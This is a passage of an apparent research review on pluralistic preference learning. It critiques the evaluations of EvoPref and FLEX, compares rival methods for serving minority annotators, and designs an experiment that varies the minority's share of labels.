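This matters because EvoPref returns more than 100 adapters, while each gradient method returns one model. Suppose a cluster counted as covered if any adapter passed the threshold, and an adapter that guesses had a 5% chance of passing. At least one of 100 such adapters, guessing independently, would pass 99% of the time. The actual coverage is too low for luck to have had its full effect, but luck could explain part of the gain.

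A fairer comparison would give each gradient method a set of models too. *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo's doctoral thesis, measures coverage on a behavioural grid of 75 cells instead of prompt clusters, but these cells don't represent people either.

EvoPref averages each objective over many prompts, so it would hide a disagreement like the one over the grant. Two adapters that differ only in whether they mention the grant would have almost the same average scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, so they would probably fall into the same cell of the archive, which keeps only one of them. NSGA-II preserves different balances between the three objectives, but it doesn't detect disagreement among people about what counts as helpful.

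Some of the quality measures also overlap with the selection criteria. The safety classifier Llama Guard scored both harmlessness during evolution and safety in the final evaluation, so evolution could have favored adapters that benefited from its mistakes, and their final scores would have benefited too. For honesty, evolution used 100 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and the final evaluation used all 817, including those 100. EvoPref scored 53.3% there and ORPO 51.5%, a difference of about 15 questions. EvoPref could have gained all 15 on the questions used for selection. An evaluation on only the other 717 would show whether it still scores higher on questions that weren't used for selection.

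Guo and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the high coverage. Their formula for the expected share of preference types that the archive finds is

$$1 - e^{-\mu T / (g^m c)}$$

where $\mu = 32$ is the population size, $T = 50$ the number of generations, $g^m = 1{,}000$ the number of cells, and $c \approx 4$ the average number of cells per preference type. They report a prediction of about 80%, close to the observed coverage. With these values, though, the formula gives 33%. It gives 80% only if one leaves out $c$, so the close match doesn't support the theory.

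### Subgroup fairness

Research on fair classifiers deals with a similar problem, since a classifier can be accurate on average but inaccurate for a small group. In *Genetic programming approaches to learning fair classifiers*, La Cava and Moore (2020) proposed FLEX, a version of ε-lexicase selection in which each case is a group of people, such as women, who share one attribute. At every filtering step, a coin toss decides whether classifiers are selected for low error on the current group or for a small difference between that error and their overall error.

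La Cava and Moore hoped that a random sequence of groups would also protect people who belong to several groups at once, but this would fail in their own example of unfairness. They imagine a classifier that makes all its errors on Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally large, its error rate is the same for men, women, Black people and white people. FLEX measures errors only by race and by sex separately, so its fairness filters would not detect the unfairness.

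The experiments tested FLEX on four datasets with between 395 and 2,020 records each, covering community crime rates, income, bar exams and school achievement. There were 50 evolutionary runs per dataset, each with 100 classifiers and up to 100 generations. The final sets of classifiers were judged by how well they covered the possible trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

FLEX did not differ significantly overall from ε-lexicase selection with individual records as cases. On the main measure, both did significantly better than tournaments and NSGA-II. But the random initial population, with no selection, did about as well as ε-lexicase selection and significantly better than FLEX, so these results are not good evidence for lexicase selection. Each classifier fits a logistic regression to its features, so even the random classifiers had learned from the data. The datasets are small,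 and La Cava and Moore suspect that fairness was overfitted, because the worst-treated group in the training data may not be the worst-treated group in the test data.

The fairness measure also gives small groups little weight, because it multiplies the gap in error rates by the group's share of the data. If the false positive rate is 30 percentage points higher in a group that makes up 1% of the data, the measure is at most 0.003. A gap of two percentage points in a group that makes up half the data can count for 0.01. A method could therefore do well on this measure while treating a small minority badly.

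Later studies of fairness mostly compare summary scores instead of separate cases. *Optimizing fairness tradeoffs in machine learning with multiobjective meta-models* (2023) recommends returning a set of trade-offs, because nobody knows in advance whether a small gain in fairness will raise error by 1% or 50%. *Fair Feature Selection* (2023) compares two genetic algorithms that choose inputs for a classifier. The one that considers accuracy and fairness in order of priority produced better results overall than the one based on dominance. *FairRF* (2026) uses evolutionary search to find trade-offs for people who belong to several protected groups.

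These problems also differ from conflicting preferences because there is a correct answer for every person, and one classifier can in principle be right about everyone. A specialist that works for only one group would be unfair as a classifier, but in preference learning it may be exactly what that group needs.

### Annotator identities and rival methods

No one seems to have published an independent replication of POPL, or an experiment that runs lexicase selection on data recording which annotator gave each preference. Researchers need that record to check whether a surviving candidate represents a real person or group. With only one label per comparison, they can't tell a specialist from a model that fits unrelated mistakes.

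In their work on calibrated reward ensembles, Halpern and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset with about four votes per pair and an average majority of 63%. Four coin tosses produce an average majority of 69%. Although each pair has several votes, they are too evenly divided to establish that the same people consistently take the same side.

POPL also needs to be compared with stronger methods. The calibrated ensembles are an obvious candidate, since they keep up to eight reward models and don't use annotator identities. To check that the models differed, Halpern and colleagues had each one rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings were clearly distinct, though less so on the small dataset of Reddit summaries. Distinct rankings don't show that any model matches a group of people, which they didn't test.

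Other competing methods do use users' identities. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues describes methods that represent each user by a few numbers in a shared space, which a developer can estimate from a handful of that user's choices. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses clustering to build separate reference models for the majority and the minority, then trains a single policy that adapts to the user. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has a language model help each user work out their preferences in conversation, then turns those preferences into a reward.

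Methods for several named objectives are less suitable. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model on rewards such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The method temporarily ignores an objective that is getting worse if the others gain enough. This may help training escape a poor compromise, but a minority would have reason to worry about a rule that lets the majority's gains offset the minority's losses. The method also requires a separate reward for each objective, which a developer doesn't have when the context is hidden.

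### A decisive experiment

A decisive experiment would vary the minority's share of the labels and keep everything else the same. Researchers could recruit two groups of people who consistently disagree about something the prompt doesn't reveal, such as whether an answer should be brief or thorough. Demographic categories often don't predict such preferences, so it would be better to sort people by their choices on pilot questions. The researchers would repeat those questions on another day and exclude anyone whose choices weren't stable.

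Suppose each training set has 20,000 labels from 500 people, with 40 labels per person. The last column applies the earlier survival formula for 100 generations, on the favourable assumption that a specialist's chance of selection equals the minority's share:

| Minority share | People in the minority | Minority labels | Population for 95% survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 200 | 754 |
| 3% | 15 | 600 | 249 |
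| 10% | 50 | 2,000 | 72 |
| 30% | 150 | 6,000 | 22 |

One round of data collection would be enough for all four training sets. The researchers need 150 minority members and 495 majority members for training, plus 50 people from each group for the final test, for a total of 745 people and about 30,000 labels. The people in the final test must not contribute training labels, because a model could otherwise succeed by memorising individuals.

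In the main version, both groups should label the same pairs. In a second version, they should label different pairs, so that POPL's theorem no longer holds and one flexible model might fit everyone's training labels. If the specialists survive in the first version but not in the second, developers will know they have to collect overlapping labels.

Every method should get the same total computing time, including the time to train the underlying reward model and extract its features. Each should also keep the same number of models, for example eight, since a larger set is more likely to contain a good match by luck. POPL therefore requires a way to reduce its population without using group labels. If specialists make up 1% of 1,000 candidates, eight random picks include at least one specialist only about 8% of the time. Grouping similar candidates and keeping one from each group would probably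 work better, but this also needs testing.

The baselines should include calibrated ensembles and separate reward models for clusters of annotators. Clustering requires annotator identities, so POPL should also be run in a version that groups comparisons by annotator. Two simpler controls would show whether lexicase selection itself matters. One would run the same evolutionary loop with tournament selection, and the other would add the same amount of noise without selection. A third control should replace the minority's labels with an equal number of random mistakes, to measure how often the method produces specialists for a nonexistent minority.

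In the final test, each new person would use 10 of their 40 comparisons to choose one of the eight models. The other 30 would measure how well that model predicts their choices. Like the held-out checks described earlier, this separation guards against models that did well on the first 10 comparisons by luck.

The main result should be accuracy on contested pairs, reported separately for each group. If people choose against their own preference 10% of the time, the majority's model will predict about 10% of the minority's choices on these pairs, and a perfect minority model will predict about 90%. Overall accuracy would hide this difference. If the groups disagree on one pair in ten and the minority is 1%, a method that ignores the minority loses less than 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy.

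With 50 people per group and a standard deviation of 15 points between people, each group's average would have a standard error of about two points. That is precise enough to distinguish a method that serves the minority from one that doesn't, but not to rank two good methods. The researchers should also record how many specialists the population contains in each generation. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a method failed because random variation never produced a specialist, because selection eliminated it, or because the final reduction to eight models discarded it.

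If lexicase selection works as the theory suggests, a population of 1,000 should serve the minority at all four minority shares, while a population of 100 should fail at 1% and 3%. If clustered reward models do as well as POPL with the same computing time, a developer who has annotator identities has little reason to use POPL. If the noise-only control does as well as POPL, the result is due to the population's variety rather than the selection rule.

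Finally, the researchers should train a language model on each chosen reward model and ask the same people to compare its answers blind with those of a model trained on the averaged loss. Predicting someone's choices between existing answers doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will write answers they prefer. Searching over last layers takes little computation, so the main resource needed would be people's time.
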